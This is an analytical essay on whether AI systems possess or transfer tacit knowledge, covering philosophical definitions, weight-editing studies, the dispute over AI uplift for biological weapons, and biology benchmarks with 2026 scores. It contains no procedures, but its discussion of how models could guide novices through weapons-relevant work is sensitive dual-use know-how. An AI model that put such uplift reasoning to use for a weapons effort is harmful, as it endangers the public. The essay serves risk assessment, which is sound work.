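The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when one internal state is the common cause of all the behaviour the rule describes. The system does not have to store the rule as a statement and look it up, as explicit knowledge would require. But behaving as if it followed the rule is not enough, because the same behaviour can fit more than one rule. For example, a program that tells cats from dogs might fit equally well the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils.

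The philosopher W. V. Quine challenged Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of rules describe the same speech, so Quine asked what could make one of them the set that speakers really use. Davies answers that the right set is the one that matches the causes of speech inside the speaker.

Budding explains his conditions with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

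1. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Davies calls this semantic description, and sentences about the Eiffel Tower meet it easily.
2. All the sentences about the Eiffel Tower must lead to "Paris" through a single shared cause, and all those about the Brandenburg Gate must lead to "Berlin" through another. This is causal systematicity.
3. The sentences about the Eiffel Tower must have some physical property in common inside the network, which sends each of them to the shared cause. Davies calls this syntactic structure, although it has nothing to do with grammar.

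Testing whether the second condition holds requires altering the network's components as well as observing its behaviour. Suppose one network has memorised 20 separate sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and another produces its answers to all 20 through a common cause. Both answer "Paris" every time. If someone alters the component behind one answer so that that answer becomes "Rome", the memorising network changes only that answer. The other network changes all 20, while its answers about the Brandenburg Gate stay the same.

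Davies denied that typical neural networks meet the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases need not share any property that would make the same cause operate on both. He concluded that descriptions of networks in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true.

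Budding replies that his third condition is too strict. An LLM turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She proposes that related inputs need only have similar embeddings, provided the model then processes them in the same way.

Her evidence that it does comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied an early LLM called GPT-J. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer about a landmark, then restored the activity piece by piece and found that certain middle layers mattered most for bringing the answer back. They then rewrote the weights in those layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to paraphrases they had not edited and left most unrelated facts alone. When the edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that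 people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

This is good evidence that GPT-J had not simply memorised separate sentences, but weaker evidence that each fact has one common cause. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases or altered unrelated answers, and Budding reports that Hase and colleagues (2023) were about as successful at changing a fact when they edited other parts of the model. She accepts that a fact may be spread over several layers. Closeness between embeddings also does not guarantee a common cause in the way a shared property was meant to, so her case depends almost entirely on the results of editing the weights. She calls the evidence preliminary.

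Davies defines tacit knowledge by how a system holds a piece of information, not by whether people can state it. A model can therefore have tacit knowledge, in his sense, of something that is thoroughly codified for everyone else, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which any guidebook gives. Meeting his conditions would not show that a model has learned anything a baker knows but cannot put into words. People might also be able to state what the model knows tacitly. Budding distinguishes rules that are hard to state, because researchers can find them in a network only with special tools, from internal structures that nobody could describe even in principle. The experiments on landmarks concern the first kind.

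She also notes a dispute about whether "knowledge" is the right word. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France has the concept of a capital and can use the fact for many purposes. The states Davies describes may serve only one purpose, as a speaker's grasp of grammar serves to form sentences.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have rejected the idea that experts' skill consists of rules, even hidden ones. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he argued that beginners follow rules because they have nothing better, whereas experts respond directly to a whole situation. In his view, what experts notice depends on having a body, with its own needs and ways of moving. A baker, for example, notices slack dough because she feels it sag in her hands and has to get the bread out by seven. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas draw on Dreyfus to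 argue that bodily skills and shared practices contain knowledge that nobody can separate from them.

Dreyfus aimed this argument mainly at programs that worked from stated rules. He later accepted that neural networks avoid it, but he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had needs and a body like ours.

Machines have since done well at some tasks that seemed to call for such a response to the whole. AlphaGo could play Go without hands because a move is only a choice of a point on a grid. Recognising a face was Polanyi's own opening example of tacit knowing in *The Tacit Dimension*. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that identifies up to 30 people at once through a webcam, by turning each face into numbers that nobody can interpret. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes it, but machine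 face recognition is now so common that the point hardly depends on their account. These cases count against the claim that such tasks require a human body. They leave open whether the machine has the tacit knowledge that a person has, and they have no bearing on kneading, which is done by hand.

A medical finding from 2025 supports Dreyfus's view of human skill. Chuma and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After a few months of routine AI assistance, the doctors found fewer adenomas when working without it than they had before it was introduced. We would expect this if skill lasts only as long as people exercise it, although a before-and-after difference can have other explanations.

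### Collins on membership

Collins has long disagreed with Dreyfus about how much the body matters. He points to a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, yet she talked fluently about a world she knew largely from books other people had read to her. If she could learn this much through language, a model's lack of hands need not stop it from doing so too. But Collins holds that people acquire collective tacit knowledge by being members of a society, and that a model is not a member of one.

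This position is harder to maintain in its original form now that LLMs take in an enormous amount of what a society writes. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2025) accepts that neural networks have become startlingly better at handling language and could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He objects that they have no moral compass, since they produce fabrications as fluently as facts.

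In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that language models still lack access to what experts say to each other. Small groups of experts first sort out new scientific ideas in conversation, and much of that conversation never reaches print. Their main case is a survey in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of detectors. One of them called it professional, with clear figures and well-explained equations, but they all recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they considered the paper's citations incestuous and attacks on relativity out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that a reader who had only the text would not recognise the paper as fringe science.

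But the physicists gave most of these reasons as soon as Collins asked. By his own classification, that part of their knowledge was relational, and a model can now learn from his published list. His better point is that the list isn't enough to decide a new case. Someone could calculate how often a journal cites itself, but an expert would still have to judge how much is too much in a small field.

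Collins and Thorne also tested models on variations of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows hides no prize, and the contestant raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3 by switching to the last door. A small change can make the well-known answer wrong. For example, if the host offers the switch without opening a door, every door still has a 1/3 chance and switching gains nothing. ChatGPT failed a variation by Colin Fraser in 2023, but models were solving it about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had written about the variation in the meantime, or to corrections made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new variation, on which a panel of LLMs and a panel of people gave very different answers, and predicted that the models would soon catch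 up on this one too.

That prediction makes their explanation hard to test, because they can attribute a model's failure to its lack of membership and its success to people having supplied the answer. A fairer test would give successive models new, unpublished variations of the puzzle. If later models did better on those, new discussion of the particular puzzle could not explain the improvement.

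Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 people using an AI model called Fable announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. Anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation, and the model could not have copied it because no one had found one before. Collins and Thorne could accept this result without giving up their view of research in general, because an exact test removes most of the need to know what colleagues would take seriously. They similarly see no reason why machines should not contribute to research in fields whose experts agree almost completely on assumptions and procedures, and they give molecular biology as an example.

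### Possessing, performing and teaching

Much of this dispute is about whether a model possesses tacit knowledge. Someone who wants help from the model also needs to know whether it can do the task and whether using it lets them do more.

| | What it requires | How to check | Example from the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing | The know-how is there to guide action | For a network, alter an internal state and see which behaviour changes | A baker with a broken wrist still knows how to knead |
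| Performing | The task comes out right | Judge the results on new cases | The bread machine makes an acceptable loaf |
| Teaching | Another person can do more afterwards | Compare learners who had the help with learners who did not | A retired baker corrects a pupil's hands |

A model can have and use know-how that it can't convey. The program that sorts photographs of dough can't explain its verdicts because it can only answer "ready" or "not ready". An LLM that accepts photographs can also answer "how can you tell?", but the internal state that led it to the right verdict may not influence its explanation, and Davies's conditions don't require it to. The LLM might repeat what textbooks say about dough when its verdict depended on a faint sheen that no textbook mentions. Similarly, a typist may hit the right keys without being able to say where they are.

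The mathematicians' experience suggests that the ability to produce a result can exceed the ability to teach it, even when the result itself is completely explicit. According to Chuma and colleagues, Terence Tao observed that people who obtain results by prompting an AI often cannot answer questions about them or give talks, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. He wrote his own "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample to understand it. Grant Sanderson, who makes films explaining mathematics, said that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". Chuma and colleagues conclude that a formal check moves the tacit part of the work without removing it, because what guides the search remains in weights that no one can read. These are observations rather than measurements, and a result that is a few months old is bound to have fewer good explanations than an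 old one. Chuma and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had help from an AI system understood the library less well afterwards than those who did not.

A language model can help teach a skill without having tacit knowledge of it. For example, it can tell a beginner to use lukewarm water in bread dough because a baker once wrote that down, and the advice will improve the beginner's loaf. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that LLMs could also help people put implicit or context-dependent ideas into explicit language. The model would then supply only the wording for an expert's know-how. Researchers have begun to test this by having models explain experts' decisions.

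People can also gain from a model that teaches them nothing. A beginner who photographs each dough and waits for a model to label it "ready" may bake better bread while she has her phone, and that counts as uplift. To test whether she has learned to judge dough, she would have to bake again without the phone.

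## What each definition implies about help from AI

An AI system might tell a beginner something about bread, look at a picture of her dough, or run a machine that kneads it. A definition of tacit knowledge can rule out one kind of help and leave the others open. Asking whether AI overcomes "the tacit knowledge barrier" therefore makes little sense without specifying what the system does.

### Five kinds of help

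An LLM can supply some details that were left off the recipe card. The baker never mentioned that the water should be lukewarm, but many other people have, and a model trained on their recipes can pass it on. Brookings, an American think tank, says more generally that AI most readily substitutes for knowledge that people can easily transfer. But a model could only guess the name of the baker's mill, because she keeps it secret.

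The card's reader may not know that anything is missing, so he may never ask. AI systems have the same problem when they do the work themselves. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent, an AI system that writes software on its own, working on a project with undocumented conventions. The agent submitted a well-structured program that failed every test, and it gave no sign of having missed anything. The remedy in *PRAXIS* is to collect such conventions during development and supply them whenever the agent works on the code they apply to. A baking assistant would likewise have to mention the water without being asked.

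A model can also diagnose what has gone wrong. If a beginner describes a dense loaf or sends a photograph, the model can suggest that the dough needed longer to rise. A model that could see the board might remind Ryle's bad chess player of the right maxim when he needed it. But a model can use only the information it receives. Abi Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge: The Missing Factor in AI Bio Risk Assessments* that experienced laboratory workers can catch the faint smell of a contaminated culture before anything looks wrong under a microscope. A user who hasn't noticed the smell won't report it to the model.

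Learning from records of experts' work removes the need to ask experts to explain themselves. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They drew on 700 real conversations in which a young pupil made a mistake. For each mistake, they had a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. They showed examples to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had it write out the steps experts use to decide what to say.

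They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and divided them into five groups of 85 to 99. Three groups received steps written by the model, which had seen the conversations when writing for two of the groups but not for the third. The fourth group received a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and the fifth received no advice. Everyone replied to five new mistakes. The steps that the model drew from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the method based on experts' own accounts did. Further analysis suggested that the model had learned how experts communicate a correction.

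GPT-4o scored each reply for usefulness, care and human tone, and experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies as a check. The study did not measure whether children learned anything. Cho and colleagues say the result reaffirms Polanyi's "we can know more than we can tell". That is true of the experts, who had told the interviewers less than they knew. But the model put some of what they had left out into words, which counts against the stronger claim that nobody could. Tutoring by text also suits the method unusually well, because the record contains the whole performance, whereas a film of our baker would leave out how the dough feels.

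An AI system could correct a person while she practises, as the baker does when she tells her nephew "not the wrist, the weight behind it". Olvera says AI can already give live feedback on video of laboratory work. A camera can record the angle of a wrist, but not the pressure of the hand or the stickiness of the dough.

Finally, a system can do the physical work in the person's place. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. She adds that today's automated laboratories serve particular projects and that experts have to recalibrate them for each new workflow.

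Automating manual work may also make it harder for people to learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that a novice can't easily borrow money to buy expertise, because a lender couldn't repossess it. Novices instead work in exchange for mentorship. If a machine weighs the flour and washes the tins, an apprentice has less to offer the baker in return for her teaching.

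### What the definitions allow

In 2017, Sanzogni and colleagues compared Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge with what AI could do at the time. They thought that machines that react to stimuli could handle some somatic knowledge, and that programs that record how objects are related could articulate some relational knowledge. But they thought most AI still automated decisions that people had already put into words. The table below adds other definitions and separates the five kinds of help.

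| Definition | Stating what nobody wrote down | Diagnosing a problem | Learning from experts' records | Correcting practice | Replacing the hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polanyi: relying on some things while attending to others | Useful to people who can already understand and apply it | Useful if they can pick out what to report | Finds rules that learners must still absorb by practising | Speeds up a discovery that learners must make themselves | Does the task without the user's knowing how |
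| Ryle: know-how that does not consist of truths | Gives beginners a method, not mastery | Brings up the right maxim at the right time | States methods that experts follow without having written them down | Supplies the correction that learners need | Does the task, but the user gains no know-how |
| Nonaka: knowledge that people can convert | Words may be enough | Works if someone has put the signs of trouble into words | Converts what experts did not say | Helps turn instructions into habit | Builds converted knowledge into a machine |
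| Cowan and colleagues: knowledge that nobody has codified, often because of the cost | Makes codifying cheaper | Explains the codebook to its reader | Makes codifying cheaper, unless nobody could do it at any price | Raises the benefit of each use | Removes a reason to codify for human readers |
| Collins, relational | Closes the gap unless someone is keeping a secret | Finds gaps that the learner did not know to ask about | Works if the records contain the missing detail | Works, but words would often do | Works if the designers know the missing detail |
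| Collins, somatic | Directs attention but does not train the body | Identifies the fault, not the feel of doing it right | May explain the movement without conveying it | Helps, because the learner is practising | Possible in principle |
| Collins, collective | Gives a snapshot that goes out of date | Depends on knowing the local standard | Captures past judgements, not the next change in taste | Needs someone who keeps up with the community | Does the movements, but members still judge the result |

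The definitions differ most on how much statements can help a person do a task. Nonaka thinks words may be enough, whereas Polanyi and Ryle think they are useless to a person who cannot apply them. The definitions differ much less on machines, because none of them implies that a task can be done only the way a person does it. Results from a chatbot that only writes are therefore better evidence about who is right than results from a robot.

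None of the definitions rules out correction during practice, so words may help someone learn a skill even if no words describe it. In the children's game of hot and cold, one child hides a thimble and says only "warmer" or "colder" while another looks for it. These words don't describe where the thimble is, but they help the second child find it sooner. An AI system that watched someone knead dough and said "harder" or "too hard" at the right moments might help in the same way, even if nobody could describe the right pressure.

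### The dispute over biological weapons

Some safety assessments of AI models have relied on the idea that novices lack the tacit knowledge needed to make biological weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this reliance creates a false sense of security. The paper's treatment of the term "tacit knowledge" has drawn as much attention as its conclusion.

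An earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, describes tacit knowledge as skills that people gain through hands-on experience and cannot easily put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the RAND paper, points out that, under this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words.

Brent and McKelvey break technical work into "elements of success" that a language model can describe, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures. As evidence, they cite past efforts to document difficult biological work and the case of a Norwegian extremist who, without formal scientific training, carried out complex chemical syntheses before an attack in 2011. They also questioned three AI models from 2024, since superseded, and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that assessors should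 stop presuming that tacit knowledge is a barrier and test how well models guide people through each element.

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people cannot put into words.
2. Success at a technical task depends on a number of elements.
3. A language model can describe each of these elements in words.
4. So none of the elements is tacit.
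5. So a lack of tacit knowledge will not stop a motivated novice who has the model.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises this kind of argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, although she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She objects that analysts avoid the problem by defining tacit knowledge narrowly, as "verbalizable techniques or laboratory tips". She accepts that some tacit knowledge fits this definition and that scientists can put it into words when they work side by side. But she says the analysts leave out personal, communal and organisational knowledge. She argues that people need all of these to repeat or adapt past work, and that no individual can possess them all.

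She says personal knowledge can be unconscious, so two people working together may pass on an important habit without either noticing. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she gives the example of scientists who say their cells look happy. They learn to see this from experience and would struggle to explain it to anyone without that experience.

She also objects that users without enough initial skill can't tell whether a model's advice is right. She cites recent experiments in which AI-generated instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Even perfect instructions would still be explicit information, which she thinks gives users neither laboratory skill nor the ability to adapt a procedure to local water, equipment and staff. Her main historical example is the Stepnogorsk plant, where extensive protocols were not enough.

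### What the definitions cannot settle

Both arguments rely on a definition where they need evidence. In Brent and McKelvey's argument, step 4 follows from the earlier steps, but step 5 does not follow from step 4 without the further premise that novices can carry out each element after reading a description of it. Ryle's chess player is a reason to doubt that premise.

The definition also makes the barrier look smaller than it is. If knowledge stops being tacit once someone has described it, every new description counts as shrinking the barrier, even if nobody can do more than before. The Belfer Center at Harvard writes that language models can help substitute for "previously tacit knowledge" acquired over decades. The word "previously" suggests that the knowledge is no longer tacit, but a description of kneading does not by itself give a novice the skill. The definition's use of "easily"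 is also a problem, because if tacit knowledge is what people cannot easily say, describing it with great effort does not show that it was never tacit.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines tacit knowledge as skill that nobody can put into words. By that definition, a chatbot can't transfer the skill, because it produces words. But words can still help people learn a skill, as cookery books do. They may tell people what to practise, or stop them practising the wrong thing. The definition doesn't establish whether a novice with a chatbot can succeed, because that depends on how much skill the task requires and how quickly the novice can acquire it by practising with advice.

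A person who wants a result does not always need to repeat past work. The laser builders who used banister rail for their electrodes did not reproduce the original design, and a bread machine makes bread without doing everything a baker does. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that all kinds of tacit knowledge are necessary is most plausible when the aim is an exact copy. The claim needs separate support for each task in which a rougher version would be good enough.

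Both sides could cite one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews as evidence. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could produce a particular weapon, and he first said it would be easy. She then had him go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he added something else the group would have to know or obtain, and by the end he concluded that it was not so simple. Brent and McKelvey could say that he had put a good deal of expertise into words in response to ordinary questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could say that he had named skills without conveying any of them, and that his first answer shows how badly experts judge what novices lack.

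The Norwegian case is also ambiguous. It is good evidence that a person can sometimes acquire difficult skills without formal training or a mentor. But *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* notes that the Norwegian man's own account describes repeated troubleshooting and choices that depended on circumstances, not just following instructions. He may have needed tacit knowledge and acquired it by practising. He is also only one person, chosen because he succeeded, and we don't know how many people tried something similar and gave up.

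He relied on the internet years before language models existed, so his success is part of the baseline against which uplift from AI is measured. If many people could do what he did with the internet alone, an AI system would have less to add. Brent and McKelvey's example therefore supports their claim about AI less than it supports their claim that the barrier is weaker than assessors think.

Breaking a task into elements is still useful if someone measures each one. In an invented example, making croissants takes eight steps, which succeed or fail independently and must all go right. With the internet alone, a novice has a 70 per cent chance of getting each of seven steps right and a 10 per cent chance at the eighth, rolling the butter into the dough by hand. An AI system raises the chance at each of the seven steps to 95 per cent but doesn't change the chance at the eighth.

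- Internet only: 0.70⁷ × 0.10 ≈ 0.008, or about 1 batch in 120.
- Internet and AI system: 0.95⁷ × 0.10 ≈ 0.070, or about 1 batch in 14.

The risk ratio is about 8.5, but 93 per cent of the batches still fail. Both figures are accurate, so people who worry about AI can report a large uplift and people who trust in tacit knowledge can report that nearly everyone failed. Neither group would learn from the word "tacit" how bad the rolling was or whether it improved after a weekend's practice.

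Revill and Jefferson (2014) took a position between the two sides years before language models entered the dispute. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, they argued that information and communications technology had helped to partially erode some aspects of the tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their argument doesn't treat tacit knowledge as a single barrier that either stops a novice or doesn't, but it leaves open which aspects have eroded and by how much.

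### Four predictions

The definitions are easier to test when they give predictions about who will benefit from which kind of help. The following predictions are this report's own, and no writer cited above states all of them in this form.

1. Text helps most where the gap is relational.
2. Where the gap is somatic, demonstration and practice help more than text.
3. Where the gap is collective, access to the particular community or workplace decides how much a system can help.
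4. If Polanyi is right, help from words grows with the skill that the user already has.

The prediction about relational gaps follows from Collins's view that people could state the missing knowledge. If bakers fail because the card leaves out the lukewarm water, a sentence about it should help as much as a visit. The exceptions are secrets and details the learner doesn't know to ask about. A system that asks its own questions, such as how warm the kitchen is, should therefore do better than one that waits to be asked. The prediction would fail if novices who received and understood every missing detail in writing still did much worse than novices who had watched a silent demonstration.

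A relational definition also makes it possible to test tacit knowledge in writing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tacit-knowledge questions as meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field but answerable by tracking down paper authors or knowing people who do the work. An answer that someone can get by asking is relational in Collins's sense, but it would not be tacit under a definition that excludes whatever people can put into words.

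A test of somatic gaps should compare people who spend the same time on the task, some with written advice and others with a demonstration or someone to correct them. If the gap is somatic, those with written advice should improve mainly through practice. In line with this, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that demonstration may convey sterile technique and visual assessment of cells better than text does.

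Collins's example of cycling on the Moon makes the prediction more precise, since it implies that text should help more with slow hand skills than with fast ones. For example, a beginner can pause to read the next instruction while folding croissant dough, but not while tossing a pancake.

How well a model fills collective gaps should depend on its access to a community as well as its general ability. A model trained on every book on bread may predict what this town will buy less accurately than a weaker model given last month's sales and complaints. If the weaker model stops receiving such updates, its advantage should fade as tastes change. Collins and Thorne argue that as a science develops, people write down some of its tacit knowledge but "never all of it". If so, models should help more in settled fields than in new ones, where people still share more of the important knowledge through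 conversation.

Some local knowledge is relational rather than collective in Collins's sense. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study, one scientist said that AI could draft small pieces of an experiment but could not plan a whole one, because that requires knowing how the laboratory's stations are laid out. Someone could give a model a floor plan, so at least part of that gap is relational. The collective part is what the model would still lack if it had all the documents, such as a sense of which results colleagues will take seriously.

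Polanyi's view leads to the most distinctive prediction. If people can use words only by applying them tacitly, those who already have some skill should get more from the same advice than beginners. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly says that experts are better placed to interpret a model's output. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. On Nonaka's view, by contrast, a beginner might gain as much as anyone, or more, because she lacks most of the knowledge the words contain.

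Testing this is harder than it sounds, because skilled people have less room to improve. Let s be a person's chance of success without help, and let a be the share of her failures that advice would turn into successes. The uplift is then

uplift = a × (1 − s)

Suppose that a equals s, so that a person who succeeds half the time can use advice to avoid half of her failures. This toy assumption reflects the idea that people need skill to use advice.

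| Success without help | Success with advice | Uplift in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.1 |

By assumption, advice is more useful to more skilled people in every row, but the uplift in percentage points rises and then falls. The risk ratio falls throughout, so a researcher who looked only at that column would conclude that beginners benefit most and that Polanyi was wrong.

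A fairer test would give each group tasks that about half its members can do without help, such as a white loaf for beginners and croissants for people who bake every week, so that every group has the same room to improve. The advice would also need to be equally good for each task, since a model may give better advice about white bread than about croissants. If Polanyi is right, both measures should then rise with skill. Cho and colleagues' experiment can't test this prediction because everyone who received the advice was a novice.

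## Written tests that claim to measure tacit knowledge

Comparing learners with and without an AI system takes time and money, so developers usually start by giving the system written questions. Some of these question sets have "tacit knowledge" in their names, which looks like a contradiction if tacit knowledge is what nobody can put into words. Psychologists faced the same objection in the 1980s, when they began giving managers written tests.

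### Rating what a manager should do

In 1985 Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg set out to measure the practical knowledge that people need to succeed at work but that nobody usually states or teaches. In tests of this kind, people read about a situation at work and a list of possible responses, then rate how good each response would be. No textbook has the answers, so scorers compare the ratings with those of people who have done well in the occupation. One common method adds up the squared differences:

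D = Σ (rᵢ − eᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the test-taker's rating of response i, eᵢ is the experts' average rating, and a lower D is a better score. In an invented example, a bakery's best baker has started arriving late, and two candidates for manager rate three responses from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

| Response | Experts' average | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him privately what has changed | 6 | 6 | 4 |
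| Warn him in front of the others | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait another month | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Anna's D is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and Ben's is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Anna scores better because she agrees more closely with the experts. Her better score matters only if people who agree with the experts also do better work.

*Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, a study for the US Army, tested this with officers who led platoons, companies and battalions. The officers took a tacit-knowledge test for military leaders, the one for managers and an established test of mental ability. The researchers also surveyed how effective the officers were as leaders, to see whether the military test predicted effectiveness better than traditional measures. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas describe a longer study by Lievens and Sackett (2012), who followed medical students into their careers. A situational judgement test, which asked the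 students how they would deal with people in particular situations, predicted their job performance up to nine years later and captured something that cognitive measures did not.

These results are a good reason to think the tests measure something useful. But if senior colleagues supply both the expert answers and the performance ratings, a person might score well on the test and be rated highly because they hold the same opinions as those colleagues.

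The bakery question may capture knowledge that the person taking the test cannot put into words, though a sceptic could object that the answer, "ask him privately what has changed", is itself in words. Anna may recognise the best response without being able to think of it herself or say why it is best, just as Polanyi's witness could not describe a nose but could pick it out from the police artist's pictures.

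A written test can therefore detect knowledge that its holder cannot express, but only if someone else can express it, because someone has to write the answer key. The test also doesn't show what Anna would do in practice. She might choose the private talk with the baker and then handle it badly.

### Turning laboratory experience into questions

Biologists have written similar questions for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* introduces the test under the heading "Quantifying the Tacit" and argues that people who troubleshoot experiments rely on knowledge from lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than textbooks.

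At SecureBio's request, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with some material it judged too hazardous. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image.

Each question describes an experiment and lists four to ten statements about what went wrong or what to do next. A similar question about bread might show a sliced loaf with a dense band along the bottom and list five statements about the cause and the remedy. You would earn the point only if you selected every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess would succeed 1 time in 32.

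To set a baseline, SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions matched to their specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. On average they earned 22.1 per cent of the points. The all-or-nothing scoring makes this result look worse than it is. Someone with an independent 74 per cent chance of judging each of five statements correctly gets all five right about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Raising the 74 per cent to 89 raises the score to 56 per cent. So a model can score more than twice as high as an expert by being moderately better at judging each statement.

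The experts in the baseline also weren't allowed to ask colleagues, whereas the SecureBio virologist who describes the test recalls spending much of a PhD showing pictures of cells to people down the corridor. SecureBio says each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and takes the results to show that models are better than individual experts at finding that consensus. In some cases models consistently disagreed with the answer key, which SecureBio says made it consider how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable guide.

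LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is broader. It covers reasoning about the scientific literature, interpreting figures, handling genetic sequences and understanding laboratory procedures, according to *K-Bench* (2026). The troubleshooting questions are in a part called ProtocolQA. The question writers took common published procedures, introduced serious errors and described the failed results. The test-taker has to say how to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple choice, and a later edition uses free responses. On the revised troubleshooting set, the best systems with access to software tools got about 59 to 63 per cent right, according to *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026).

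OpenAI uses both of these tests and two more that it commissioned. It reports the results in system cards, which describe how developers tested a model. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on one set of 60 multiple-choice questions. The "tacit knowledge" questions in this set are the kind described in the gpt-oss model card, which people can answer by asking an author or someone else in the field. The "troubleshooting" questions are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure.

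For the other set, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the resulting failure. Because the procedures are not online, a model can't answer by recalling them.

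### Scores in 2026

The table gives the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

| Test | Format | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions, select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
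| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that one expert in five exceeds. The threshold for the tacit-knowledge set is the score experts would get as a group by submitting their most common answer to each question. This is usually a tougher standard, because a group's most common answer tends to be better than its average member's.

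After the adjustment, Astra stays below the threshold only on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures. If models could not acquire knowledge that comes from hands-on work, we would expect Astra to do worst on TroubleshootingBench instead. But OpenAI's baselines come from only 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, and the questions may differ in ways unrelated to tacitness.

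OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could help with both research and weapons, so a raw score can understate what a model knows. It therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct, which it calls a conservative upper bound. It attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training, not greater capability.

GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October 2026, makes it possible to check how much the refusals matter. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as Astra and no extra training, but refuses less often and is available only to approved organisations. On the Gryphon questions it refused 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for Astra, and scored 78.3 per cent, 15 points higher than Astra. Since the weights are the same, this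 can hardly be because it knows more. Counting refusals as correct raised its score to only 85 per cent, lower than Astra's 90. So the adjustment probably gave Astra credit for some answers that it would have got wrong, and Astra's real score on this set is likely to be close to the experts' 80 per cent.

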